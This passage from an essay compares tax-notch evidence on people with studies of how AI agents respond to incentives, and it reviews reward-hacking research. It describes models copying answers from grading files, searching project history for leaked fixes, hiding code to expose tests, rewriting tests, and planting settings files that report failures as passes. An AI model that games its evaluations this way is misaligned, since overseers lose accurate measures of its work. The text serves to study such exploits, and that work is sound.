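In *Asymmetric labor supply responses to tax rate reform*, the published version of their experiment, Pfeil, Kasper and colleagues (2025) report that participants worked more when a flat tax replaced a progressive one, but did not work less when a progressive tax replaced a flat one. Participants' earlier experience seems to have affected their choices. The language model's choices changed sharply when the tax schedule changed. The prompt that DeBacker and Ghenis print describes only the current round, so earlier rounds may not have influenced the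 model.

DeBacker and Ghenis estimate an elasticity of at least 0.53 from the bunching, but the experiment does not support that figure. Nobody could work past the end of the dominated region, so the largest possible response was $200 of income. Under the condition Kleven and Waseem used for Pakistan, a response of that size at this notch implies an elasticity of zero.

The study is still a draft, and the researchers attribute the notch results to GPT-4o-mini in one table and GPT-4o in another. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones might make fewer mistakes.

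### Language models in the role of a taxpayer

DeBacker and Ghenis also asked models to imagine being particular taxpayers, such as a 35-year-old software engineer who earns $95,000. They told the model that the person's tax rate on extra income would rise or fall by 5 percentage points and asked what the person's taxable income would be the following year. The model chose one of five answers, from a fall of 10 per cent or more to a rise of 10 per cent or more.

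| | Average elasticity | Answers of "about the same" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.364 | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.280 | 3.1% |

DeBacker and Ghenis use two well-known estimates for people, 0.25 and 0.40, for comparison. They conclude that GPT-4o reproduces realistic frictions and that GPT-4o-mini responds too much.

The 80.5 per cent is weak evidence of frictions, because "about the same" covered any change within 2 per cent. When the engineer's rate rises from 22 to 27 per cent, the share he keeps of each extra dollar falls by 6.4 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.25, he would reduce his income by 1.6 per cent, so "about the same" would be the correct answer even if he faced no frictions.

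The task also required predicting someone else's behaviour. A model that predicts an engineer will ignore a tax change may be right about engineers, but this does not show that it would overlook the change if the money affected its own goal. Likewise, GPT-4o-mini's high elasticity may reflect poor prediction rather than good optimisation.

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, gave simulated workers more opportunity to adjust. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, with the life stories of up to 100 workers and had each worker choose its weekly hours under a tax schedule with kinks. The researchers put the results of earlier choices in the prompts, without retraining the model, and sometimes added the lesson to draw from them. In one prompt, the lesson was that working less had lowered the worker's score, so it should work more.

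After the tax rates changed, the workers' scores improved for about 120 steps and then levelled off. A model that is given an incentive only in a prompt can therefore still improve by trial and error, at least when the prompt includes some of the reasoning. However, the workers may have settled on hours that were not the best available.

### Nudges and outside options

A nudge changes how options are presented without changing their rewards. Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, gave leading language models a task designed for people. The player chooses between baskets of prizes and can pay to uncover information about them first. The experimenters sometimes preselected a basket, suggested one, or highlighted part of the information. In a fourth version, they used nudges that a model of human choice had identified as the most helpful.

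The language models responded to these nudges far more than people did, even when the cue was weak, and whether it led to a better or a worse payoff. Some models also paid too much for information, and some ignored information they had. Neither asking a model to reason step by step nor showing it examples of human choices reliably helped. Recent models trained for reasoning sometimes came close to human levels of sensitivity, but they needed much more computing.

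In an earlier preprint, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, o3-mini and several other models accepted a preselected basket much more often than people did. Gemini 1.5 Pro never accepted one unless the prompt included examples of human choices. Always accepting and always refusing are both poor strategies when the default is sometimes right.

People did not judge defaults especially well either, accepting good and bad ones at about the same rate. They did better with highlighting. When the highlighted prize was not the one worth examining, they uncovered less information about it than did the models that used good highlights well.

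*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found the opposite problem, in which models gave too little weight to the payoff from staying out of a market. Prompted models traded in a market where sellers knew better than buyers what the buyers needed, as with a car repair. Anyone could stay out, but some buyers kept going to sellers when they were earning less on average than they would have by staying out. This happened even when the prompt told the agents to be self-interested.

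That is close to a dominated choice, because the better option was available and needed no search. Some sellers also traded at a loss when their instructions told them to care about the efficiency of the whole market. This is less clearly a mistake, because they may have been pursuing that goal.

### Frictions in the instructions

People who delegate a decision to an agent may pass on some of their frictions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), participants wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, which negotiated with one another. Researchers compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. The agents did not train on the negotiation and received the incentive through the instructions.

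Although agents do not get tired or embarrassed, their results were, if anything, more spread out than those of human negotiations. Who wrote an agent's instructions often mattered more than the information or code that the agents shared. The writer's gender and personality helped predict how well the agent did, although the agent had no information about either. Some of these differences were the reverse of those found in negotiations between people.

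The researchers also found that people differed in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what they want. A similar problem could arise at a tax notch. Suppose a Pakistani trader who expects to earn 500,000 rupees tells an agent to find him as much extra work as possible, without mentioning tax. If the agent finds another 10,000 rupees of work, it has followed his instructions but left him 3,750 rupees worse off. His tax return would look like that of a trader who had not noticed the threshold.

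### Telling a cue from an incentive

A model that reacts strongly to every cue can look like a good optimiser when the cue happens to match the best choice. This could have happened in the notch experiment, where the prompt presented 20 hours as a limit. A model that treated any such limit as a target would have stopped there whether or not it had compared the payoffs.

A kink at the same place would help to separate the two explanations. If the 50 per cent rate applied only to pay from the hours beyond 20, each further hour would still leave the worker $10 better off. A model that maximised only its income would work every hour it could. One that reacted to the limit would stop at 20, like the American claimants who mistake the Earnings Test kink for a notch. Zheng and colleagues' trained workers passed a comparable test, in which the same trick saved tax under some schedules and raised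 it under another.

Premise 3 therefore has reasonable support for agents trained at length on the incentive, although the trained workers faced kinks and nobody has tested their response to a notch. The premise is only partly true for a language model that first sees the threshold in a prompt. The model has no contract to renegotiate, but it can overlook a better option or give too much weight to an irrelevant one. Models also vary in whether they err more or less than people. GPT-4o-mini made fewer dominated choices than people did at the notch, while the models in the nudge experiments were more easily led than people towards a worse payoff.

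## How often language-model agents exploit flawed scoring

In the tax and nudge experiments, the models chose from options that the researchers listed. An agent that can open files and run commands has other options, some of which raise its score without completing the task. If the answers to a test are in a nearby folder, the agent can copy them and pass a test it would otherwise have failed. The exploit rate is the share of an agent's runs in which it exploits a scoring flaw like this.

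### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on four kinds of technical work: preparing data for a statistical model, tracing faults through server logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding a damaged dataset. The agents could run commands, write code and edit files, and had 15 minutes per task. Their instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. Each model attempted 40 separate task runs and 35 chains. Most of the chains had several steps, with later steps using the results of earlier ones.

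One task asked for the ID numbers of certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. Finding them honestly took about eight commands. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a grading program file containing the right IDs, and copied them in two commands. The answer was correct, so the run counted as a success, but the monitoring software also recorded an exploit.

Thaman also wrote a harder version of every task, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks.

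| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
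| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Every standard task contained some exploit, but even R1-Zero used one in only about a seventh of its runs. In some of the other runs it may have had nothing to gain, because an agent that can pass honestly gets no extra score by cheating. The models solved about 83 per cent of the tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most and had no recorded exploits.

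The benchmark's main evidence about reinforcement learning comes from comparing two DeepSeek models that started from the same base model. V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning and had an exploit rate 23 times as high as V3's. Because all their training after the base model differed, Thaman treats the result as an association, not the isolated effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's reasoning models also had higher exploit rates than GPT-4o. The Claude 4.5 models had exploit rates of zero, although they too had some reinforcement learning, as part of a broader programme of safety training.

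The gap in exploit rates between DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95 per cent intervals are 0.1 to 2.6 per cent for V3 and 10.0 to 18.5 per cent for R1-Zero. But differences among the low-rate models mean little, and the breakdown by type of task is doubtful. It gives V3 rates of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, yet with ten runs of each type, the lowest possible rate above zero is 10 per cent, or 1.7 per cent if each run's six steps are counted separately.

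Some exploits may also have escaped detection. Thaman checked 50 runs that the software had passed as clean and found no exploits. But a sample of 50 could easily contain none even if a few per cent of all passed runs had exploits. Undetected exploits at that rate would matter a great deal for models with measured rates below 1 per cent.

Thaman then tested a hardened version that removed stray grading files, randomised intermediate results, verified each step and moved the grading program out of the agent's reach. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, a relative fall of 87.7 per cent, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (83.2 against 82.8 per cent). The 6.5 per cent figure is higher than the 4.6 per cent average of the standard rates in the table, so it probably covers a different mix of runs. The fall shows how much exploitation depends on opportunity, though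 the agents may have been just as inclined to exploit as before.

### Three reasons for a low rate

An agent may have a low exploit rate because it did not find the exploit, because it was trained not to use exploits, or because it could easily get the same score honestly. What would raise the rate depends on which of these reasons applies.

- If the agent did not find the exploit, showing it one should raise the rate.
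- If its training taught it restraint, the rate should stay low even when the agent knows the exploit and the task is hard.
- If it had an easy honest route, the rate should rise with the difficulty of the task, even if nobody gives the agent any help in finding exploits.

Thaman's harder tasks test the last of these predictions. The same exploits were available, but a successful honest solution took a median of 23 commands instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be significant on their own, so the evidence comes from the pattern across models.

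Agents may have cheated more on the harder tasks for reasons other than a human-like aversion to effort. Extra work lowers an agent's chance of finishing correctly within the time limit, so cheating may have scored higher on average than an honest attempt, as bluffing sometimes did in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments. The harder tasks also kept agents searching for longer and contained more decoys, which gave them more chances to find something to exploit.

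The chains suggest that uncertainty, as well as effort, affects how often agents exploit the scoring. Exploit rates rose moderately up to four steps and then sharply at five. In every type of task, the fifth step was the first the agent could not check, because the grader used data the agent never saw. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive at that point.

Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploit in almost 99 per cent of the harder tasks, while R1-Zero exploited more than a fifth of them. If the Claude models had avoided exploits only because the standard tasks were easy for them, their exploit rates should have risen much further on the harder ones, so restraint also played a part. But the small rise, if real, means that they did not always show that restraint.

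Such restraint also depends on whether the model treats an action as cheating. Among models whose reasoning was visible, 72 per cent of the exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut saved time. One model wrote that a folder of grading data probably contained useful summaries, so checking it first would be more efficient than scanning the logs.

### Searching for answers that are not there

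Newer models show a similar relationship with difficulty. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine coding models 20 repair tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux operating system, and ran each model three times per task. The projects' developers had already fixed these problems, so Gui removed the fixes from the project history and blocked internet access to prevent models from passing by simply copying them.

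Nearly every model looked for the fix anyway. They usually began by working on the problem honestly. When they got stuck, they searched the project's history for later changes, then the raw storage underneath it, and finally the rest of the disk. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the project's files. It tried several routes, found nothing and went back to solving the problem.

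No model searched for an answer on two very simple tasks, one of which was to correct an email address in a copyright notice. Searches were most common on tasks that models solved in some attempts but not others. Some of the actions that Gui flagged, such as listing a system folder, may have been ordinary debugging. Gui reports which models searched on which tasks but not the share of runs in which they did so, so the results do not give an exploit rate comparable with Thaman's.

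Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. It was flagged only once, for inspecting installed software during a task about a faulty build, which Gui considers normal engineering. Earlier Claude models had reportedly found future fixes in the history of public benchmark projects, so Opus 4.8 could probably search the same way. Its low rate on hard tasks is therefore better evidence of trained restraint than a low rate on easy tasks would be.

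Gui argues that the other models learned to search during reinforcement learning, in environments where the answer had leaked. That would explain why they kept looking when there was nothing to find, but Gui did not train any models to test it.

### Exploit attempts and captured reward

The searches in Gui's experiment earned nothing. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for much longer projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as building a spreadsheet program. Before the test, reviewers used an agent to look for ways to cheat and closed the ones it found. In 13.8 per cent of 1,300 runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, and in 10.2 per cent it submitted work that contained one. None of those submissions received the reward. An economist who looked only at the payoffs would see that nobody had gained from cheating but would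 miss the attempts.

Reward hacking occurred in 26.0 per cent of runs with GPT-5.5, 22.0 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7.

Where scoring is weaker, exploits can account for much of a model's apparent success. Gui cites an analysis by the coding-software company Cursor, which found that one leading model had retrieved the existing fix in most of the tasks it passed. The model's score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web.

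METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In June, it was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the working time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted runs with cheating.

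| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. But they show that cheating can earn a large reward, since the model would have scored much higher under a grader that accepted it. Excluding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks, because the model had cheated in every attempt at them. This fits the view that exploits matter most where honest success is uncertain.

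The post gives no overall cheating rate, and METR warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication because it drew on confidential information, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

### Whether models find an exploit or receive it

An agent may behave very differently once it has come across an exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small training environment to separate behaviour before and after that point. A model had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. It submitted its solution and the test as two files, so it could solve the problem, change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything.

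The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning without showing them an exploit. Only two learned to cheat. One, with 3 billion parameters, eventually cheated in about 60 per cent of its answers, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. The other six improved at the actual puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not learned to cheat and trained them on about 15,600 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. About 1.2 per cent of these answers contained a hack, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. The models still hardly ever cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but within 100 steps several had begun to, and two reached rates above 96 per cent. One of them, which the researchers examined in detail, almost always rewrote the test.

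Those models had a low rate in the first experiment largely because they had not found the exploit, as expected when an action is rarely tried. Fewer than 200 examples of it among thousands were enough to give reinforcement learning something to reward. But the same examples were not enough for every model. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated after seeing them, and the rates for two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent.

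In the best-known study of reward hacking in realistic training, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model knowledge of the exploits, and reinforcement learning then led it to use them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) followed that design and describes supplying the knowledge either through an explanation in the prompt or through extra training on documents about how the testing software works. The 2025 study is evidence that training can amplify a known exploit, but it does not measure how often a model would find one unaided.

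Hu and colleagues repeated the procedure with four open models and three exploits. The submitted program could end the test early and signal success, return an object that compared as equal to any expected answer, or add a settings file that reported failures as passes. After 500 steps of training on programming problems, all four models passed the flawed test much more often than a strict one. When the prompt included the exploits, the pass rate on the strict test stayed near zero. Telling the models not to use the exploits delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

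In the coding experiments of *SimHack* (2026), a higher initial rate of cheating did not necessarily mean that cheating reached half of all attempts sooner. The researchers could predict when it would reach that level, with a typical error of 11.3 per cent, only after modelling how training on some tasks strengthened or weakened cheating on others.

### Exploits that pass from one agent to another

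An agent can also learn an exploit from another agent's programs, without further training. Hu and colleagues gave ordinary coding models several passing programs written by a model that had learned to cheat in training. These programs were for other problems, so the new models could copy the method of cheating but not the answers. The researchers counted a program as a hack only if it contained one of the three exploits, passed the flawed test and failed the strict one.

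The results below are for references in which the most common exploit involved the settings file. The last column covers only problems where the agent's first attempt failed and it could try again after receiving the error report.

| Model | Hacked on first attempt, 3 references | Hacked on first attempt, 10 references | Hacked after a failure, 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
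| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 4.7 almost never cheated in the long software projects, but it did so in most attempts here. GPT-5.5 cheated often in the projects but almost never on its first attempts here. A model's exploit rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

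The rate also depended on the form of the exploit. It was below 20 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 when the references mostly ended the test early. Hu and colleagues note that the settings file looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, whereas a command to stop the program has no obvious place in a solution. Training against cheating may not help much if the model does not recognise the exploit as cheating.

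Most of the smaller open models copied almost nothing, possibly because they could not make the exploit work. That explanation is less convincing for GPT-5.5, a much stronger programmer. Its low rate on first attempts looks more like restraint, but it copied at a higher rate after failing. The two rates cover different sets of problems, because the second includes only those GPT-5.5 had initially failed. Even so, an evaluation that stopped at the first attempt would have missed most of its cheating.

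Hu and colleagues also passed code along a chain, in which each agent saw only passing programs by the agent before it. For a hack that is still rare, they derive the growth factor at each handover as

growth factor = number of references × chance of copying / honest pass rate

where the chance of copying applies when exactly one reference contains the hack. Suppose an agent sees five references and has a 10 per cent chance of copying. If it can solve 90 per cent of the problems honestly, the factor is 0.56 and the hack dies out, because honest solutions crowd it out of the next set of references. If it can solve only 30 per cent, the factor is 1.67 and the hack spreads. An easy honest route can therefore protect later agents as well as the one that takes it.

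The experimental results were consistent with this. Across the full set of problems, honest solutions generally reduced the share of hacks. On hard problems, hacking persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it sometimes increased. As code passed along those chains, it also accumulated comments that presented the exploit as legitimate, and the comments became more persuasive.

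When the researchers asked each agent whether its program solved the problem or merely got past the test, every model submitted fewer hacks, though most still submitted some. Separate agents that reviewed the code blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Searching for exploits before training

Developers can try to find exploits before their models do. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) describes how the team prepared coding tasks for reinforcement learning after earlier versions of its model had tended to cheat. Some of those versions had downloaded a newer release of the software they were supposed to repair and copied the fix.

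1. The team removed leftover files and later project history that could reveal the answer, and cut the tasks off from the internet.
2. A "hack agent" searched each task for remaining exploits, starting with examples from the earlier experiments.
3. The team closed the exploits it found and ran the search again, until the agent could no longer cheat successfully in any task.

The hack agent found many exploits that the team had not seen in training. This is evidence that the model's earlier exploit rate was limited partly by which exploits it found. The team also added training examples in which the model corrected its own attempts to cheat.

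During the final training run, a grading program checked for attempts that relied on a leaked or outside answer and set their reward to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent of all attempts, which could still be several hundred in each training step of about 25,000 attempts.

The search may have missed some leaks. Gui cites a blog post by Vals.ai, a company that evaluates AI models, titled "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer". Gui also tested the smaller version of MiMo-V2.6, and it searched for existing fixes on several tasks. A failed search for an answer would not count as a confirmed hack in Xiaomi's figures, so the low rate in training does not rule out that the model still looks for leaked answers when a problem is hard.

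## Which human measurements carry over to trained agents

Exploit rates and unresponsive shares measure different things, so predicting an agent's behaviour from the tax evidence requires choosing a human measurement and explaining why an agent should match it.

The agent might respond as much as people did with frictions, or as much as the same people would have without them. It might also exploit the step fully, so that every run ends on the favourable side.

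### Three predictions for the same 1,000 traders

Suppose that 1,000 traders would have earned between 300,000 and 340,000 rupees without a notch, with 25 in each 1,000-rupee band. The Pakistani notch at 300,000 rupees raises the tax rate from 5 to 7.5 per cent of all income. This creates a dominated region 8,108 rupees wide, which contains about 203 of the traders. Suppose also that 70 per cent of people cannot respond, however far they are from the cutoff, and that without frictions everyone within 20,000 rupees above the cutoff would reduce their income to it.

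| Prediction | Movers from the dominated region | Movers from further up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed human response | 61 | 89 | 150 |
| Frictionless human response | 203 | 297 | 500 |
| Full exploitation | 203 | 797 | 1,000 |

The frictionless response and full exploitation give the same predictions inside the dominated region, so a test confined to that region could not distinguish them. Their predictions differ for the 500 traders above 320,000 rupees, who prefer the extra pay to the extra leisure. Full exploitation predicts that these traders drop to 300,000 rupees, although one earning 340,000 would lose 29,500 rupees of take-home pay by doing so. That prediction is sensible for an agent that earns a reward of 1 for any income up to 300,000 rupees and nothing above it, but makes little sense for an agent whose reward is take-home pay.

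### The price of effort

Kleven and Waseem's correction removes the effect of frictions from the human response, but the corrected response still depends on people's preferences for leisure and income. An agent has such preferences only if its reward or training supplies them.

To see how much this matters, replace the traders with 1,000 agents that optimise perfectly. Each agent can earn at most what the corresponding trader would have earned without the notch. Its reward is its take-home pay minus a charge for every rupee it earns, which stands for effort. Crossing the cutoff costs the agent 7,500 rupees in extra tax, and each further rupee brings it 0.925 minus the charge. The agents that come down to the cutoff are therefore those within this distance:

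distance = 7,500 / (0.925 − charge)

| Charge per rupee earned | Distance (rupees) | Agents that come down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,108 | 203 |
| 0.40 | 14,286 | 357 |
| 0.55 | 20,000 | 500 |
| 0.70 | 33,333 | 833 |
| 0.75 | 42,857 | 1,000 |

None of these agents has friction, yet the number that respond ranges from 203 to 1,000. The frictionless human figure of 500 is correct for only one value of the charge. With no charge, the agents respond less than frictionless people would, because they have no reason to give up pay for leisure. If they could also find more work, those in the dominated region might leave it by earning more, in which case there would be no bunching below the cutoff.

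### Why a reward bar is different

When effort is more burdensome, more agents end up on the favourable side of a tax notch, but fewer reach a threshold that requires work.

Kleven and Waseem note that their result about the dominated region holds only where the tax jumps up at a threshold. If the tax falls there instead, people with zero elasticity do not respond, even without frictions, because nobody can gain both money and leisure by crossing the threshold.

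Suppose a firm pays a bonus of 5,000 rupees for finishing 100 orders, and two workers both stop at 90, ten hours of work short of the bonus. The first values his free time at 600 rupees an hour, so the ten hours are worth 6,000 rupees to him and he is right to stop. The second values his at 400 rupees an hour, so by stopping he gives up a net gain worth 1,000 rupees. Their records look the same, and a researcher who counted both as unresponsive would mistake the first worker's preference for a friction.

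The robot arm raises the same problem. With an energy charge of 0.1 per metre, the policy that started at 3 metres retreated, although throwing past the line would have scored higher. If the charge were 0.2 per metre, it would cancel the reward even for a throw of exactly 5 metres, and staying near zero would be the best policy. The arm behaves the same way in both cases, but its behaviour is a failure to optimise only in the first.

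A researcher studying agents can read these costs in the reward formula, whereas an economist has to infer them from what people do. The penalty for leaving the starting policy is harder to classify, because it is a cost when judging whether the agent optimised the full training objective, but a friction when measuring how much of the task's reward it missed.

*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) defines an agent's failure to optimise without referring to human psychology. The shortfall for each choice is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action the agent chose, and these shortfalls are added up over a run. In the version without an effort charge, an agent that earned 304,000 rupees instead of 300,000 would have a shortfall of 3,800 rupees.

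The difference between an agent's shortfall in training and its shortfall in use has two parts. One comes from changes in the environment, and the other from how well the agent generalises from its training. In experiments on two small games, agents made worse choices when the environment changed after training, and better ones when they had trained in varied environments. This measure can show how much of the gain an agent captures, but not what share of runs respond, because many small mistakes can add up to the same total as a few large ones.

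### Shared discovery and individual friction

If each of 1,000 traders independently had a 30 per cent chance of being able to respond, about 300 would respond, and the number would rarely be below 270 or above 330.

Now suppose a developer trains one policy and runs it 1,000 times, and training has a 30 per cent chance of discovering the far side of the step. The policy would tend to cross in almost every run or in almost none, although the expected number of responses, averaged over many separate trainings, is again about 300.

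Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied what decides which exploit a policy discovers. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems and used a second model as the judge of its answers. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that contains no mathematics, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers multiplied how often the untrained model produced each empty answer by how often the judge accepted it, and called the result exposure. With 256 answers in each training step,

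expected rewards per step = 256 × chance of producing it × chance of acceptance

An empty answer that the model gives 2 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. An empty answer that the model gives 0.3 per cent of the time earns only 0.7, even if the judge accepts it 90 per cent of the time. The first should become common sooner, although the second fools the judge more easily.

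Without help, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers to candidate problems fell into any of the 14 types that the researchers studied, and no run showed exploitation within 300 steps. For the main tests, they therefore mixed empty answers into an earlier stage of training. An exploit then took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, and in all 12 the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first exploit in only six of those runs. Each successful exploit was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it took hold.

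Runs with the same judge but different mixtures of examples led to different exploits, which supports the idea that copies of a policy share what it learned in training. But Lyu and colleagues counted an exploit as established once it rose by 5 percentage points in two successive tests, so their count of runs does not show that exploitation became nearly complete.

### Intermediate rates in language models

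Many exploit rates reported for language models are not close to 0 or 100 per cent, but these averages can hide extremes. An agent that always exploits one task in ten and never exploits the others has an average rate of 10 per cent. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks, but much more often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

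| Task for o3 | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Speeding up a training script | 21 of 21 |
| Building a system to solve programming contests | 12 of 28 |
| Speeding up a piece of graphics-processor code | 6 of 24 |
| All RE-Bench tasks counted | 39 of 128 |

The three tasks account for all 39 cases, so the overall rate of about 30 per cent describes none of them well. However, two of the tasks have intermediate rates, which averaging across tasks cannot explain. METR also found hacking in 6 of 18 runs of a puzzle outside RE-Bench, though that figure covers several versions.

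The rate of hacking on a single task can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 hacked in all 10 runs of a training-optimisation task. Clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the number to 3. The size of the fall is uncertain because each prompt had only ten runs and a language model judged them.

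These models were not training on the tasks in question. As METR points out, o3 received no reward for its evaluation scores, so its behaviour there reflects habits from earlier training. Khalifa and colleagues measured how far such a habit carries over by testing three models on ordinary programming problems after the models had undergone reinforcement learning on the number puzzles. Between 5 and 40 per cent of the programs that passed the visible tests looked like exploits. For one model, the rate rose from 3 per cent before reinforcement learning on the puzzles to 17 per cent after it.

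Rates near zero or 100 per cent are therefore more likely when an agent trains on the step for a long time than when it first encounters the step after deployment. Training does not always produce such rates. One of the puzzle models settled at about 60 per cent, and some of Bottman and Oblomkov's models ended with a mixture of honest answers and bluffs.

An agent's response also depends on its instructions. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, asked five language models to choose a worker's weekly hours under three tax schedules. When told to follow a score shown beside each option, the models chose the highest-scoring option in all 450 runs. The researchers then gave them an objective that conflicted with the score. Claude still chose the highest-scoring option in 711 of 720 runs, while Qwen did so in 496 and otherwise chose a mix of longer and shorter hours. When they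 departed from the highest score, GPT-mini mostly chose longer hours and GLM mostly chose shorter ones. A single human elasticity could not predict these differences between models, which emerged when the objectives conflicted.

### The case for fuller exploitation

A trader who learns to avoid a notch helps only himself unless he tells others, but once training makes an exploit common, every copy of the policy can use it. Developers can also give an agent far more attempts than any person makes.

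Training rewards contain plenty of flaws for agents to discover. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds on a theorem by Skalse and co-authors about pairs of rewards, such as the one a developer wants and the one that training uses. A pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the score on one and lowers it on the other. The theorem covers agents that can adjust their action probabilities slightly in any direction. For these agents, every pair is hackable unless the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same score.

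People can also be compared directly with the models, because METR paid human testers more for higher scores on its tasks. METR knew of only one case in which a tester hacked the scoring as the models did.

The theorem, however, proves only that a policy with a higher score and a worse result exists, and training may never reach it. If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, then under mild conditions some imperfect rewards are safe. The human comparison is also less direct than it looks, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and METR occasionally saw them do so. Others may have refrained out of honesty. The testers' behaviour is good evidence that people exploit scoring flaws less often than o3 did, but not that frictions are the reason.

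### The case against it

Many exploits are too rare for training to discover, as they were for the model that gave 19 empty answers in 174,760. Even an exploit that training discovers may not take hold. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, none did on easy problems, even at high exposure. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so the update reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as on an easy one. Training therefore gives an agent that usually succeeds honestly little push towards cheating.

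An agent that learns of the step from its prompt may also fail to work out the best choice. The models Zhang and colleagues tested picked the best option in all 89 valid answers when the scores were shown, but in only 26 of 90 when they had to calculate the scores from a formula. The models had been given the rule, so the failure came from the calculation.

But a lack of exploitation may only mean that training was too short. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) warns of this in its own tests of a method for preventing reward hacking. The agents did not hack, but most tests used a single random seed and none lasted more than 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. Some agents were too poor at the task to have any chance of hacking it. Lyu and colleagues also trained for only 300 steps, and in several of their runs a second exploit overtook the first because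 the judge accepted it more often.

When training is long, honest success is uncertain and the starting policy already crosses the step occasionally, it is therefore reasonable to expect trained agents to exploit the step more fully than people do. Outside those conditions, a prediction based on the observed human response could as easily be too high as too low.

### What the tax evidence can still predict

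Tax studies are a fairly good guide to where a step will distort behaviour. Traders just above a notch had the most to gain by moving, and agents that start near a reward threshold cross it most easily. The shape of the distortion may differ, though, because a highly random policy will land well past the threshold instead of clustering next to it.

Larger steps should usually produce a larger response, as they did among Danish workers. For agents, what matters is the step's size relative to the other rewards and penalties in training, and a larger step makes no difference to an agent that never crosses it.

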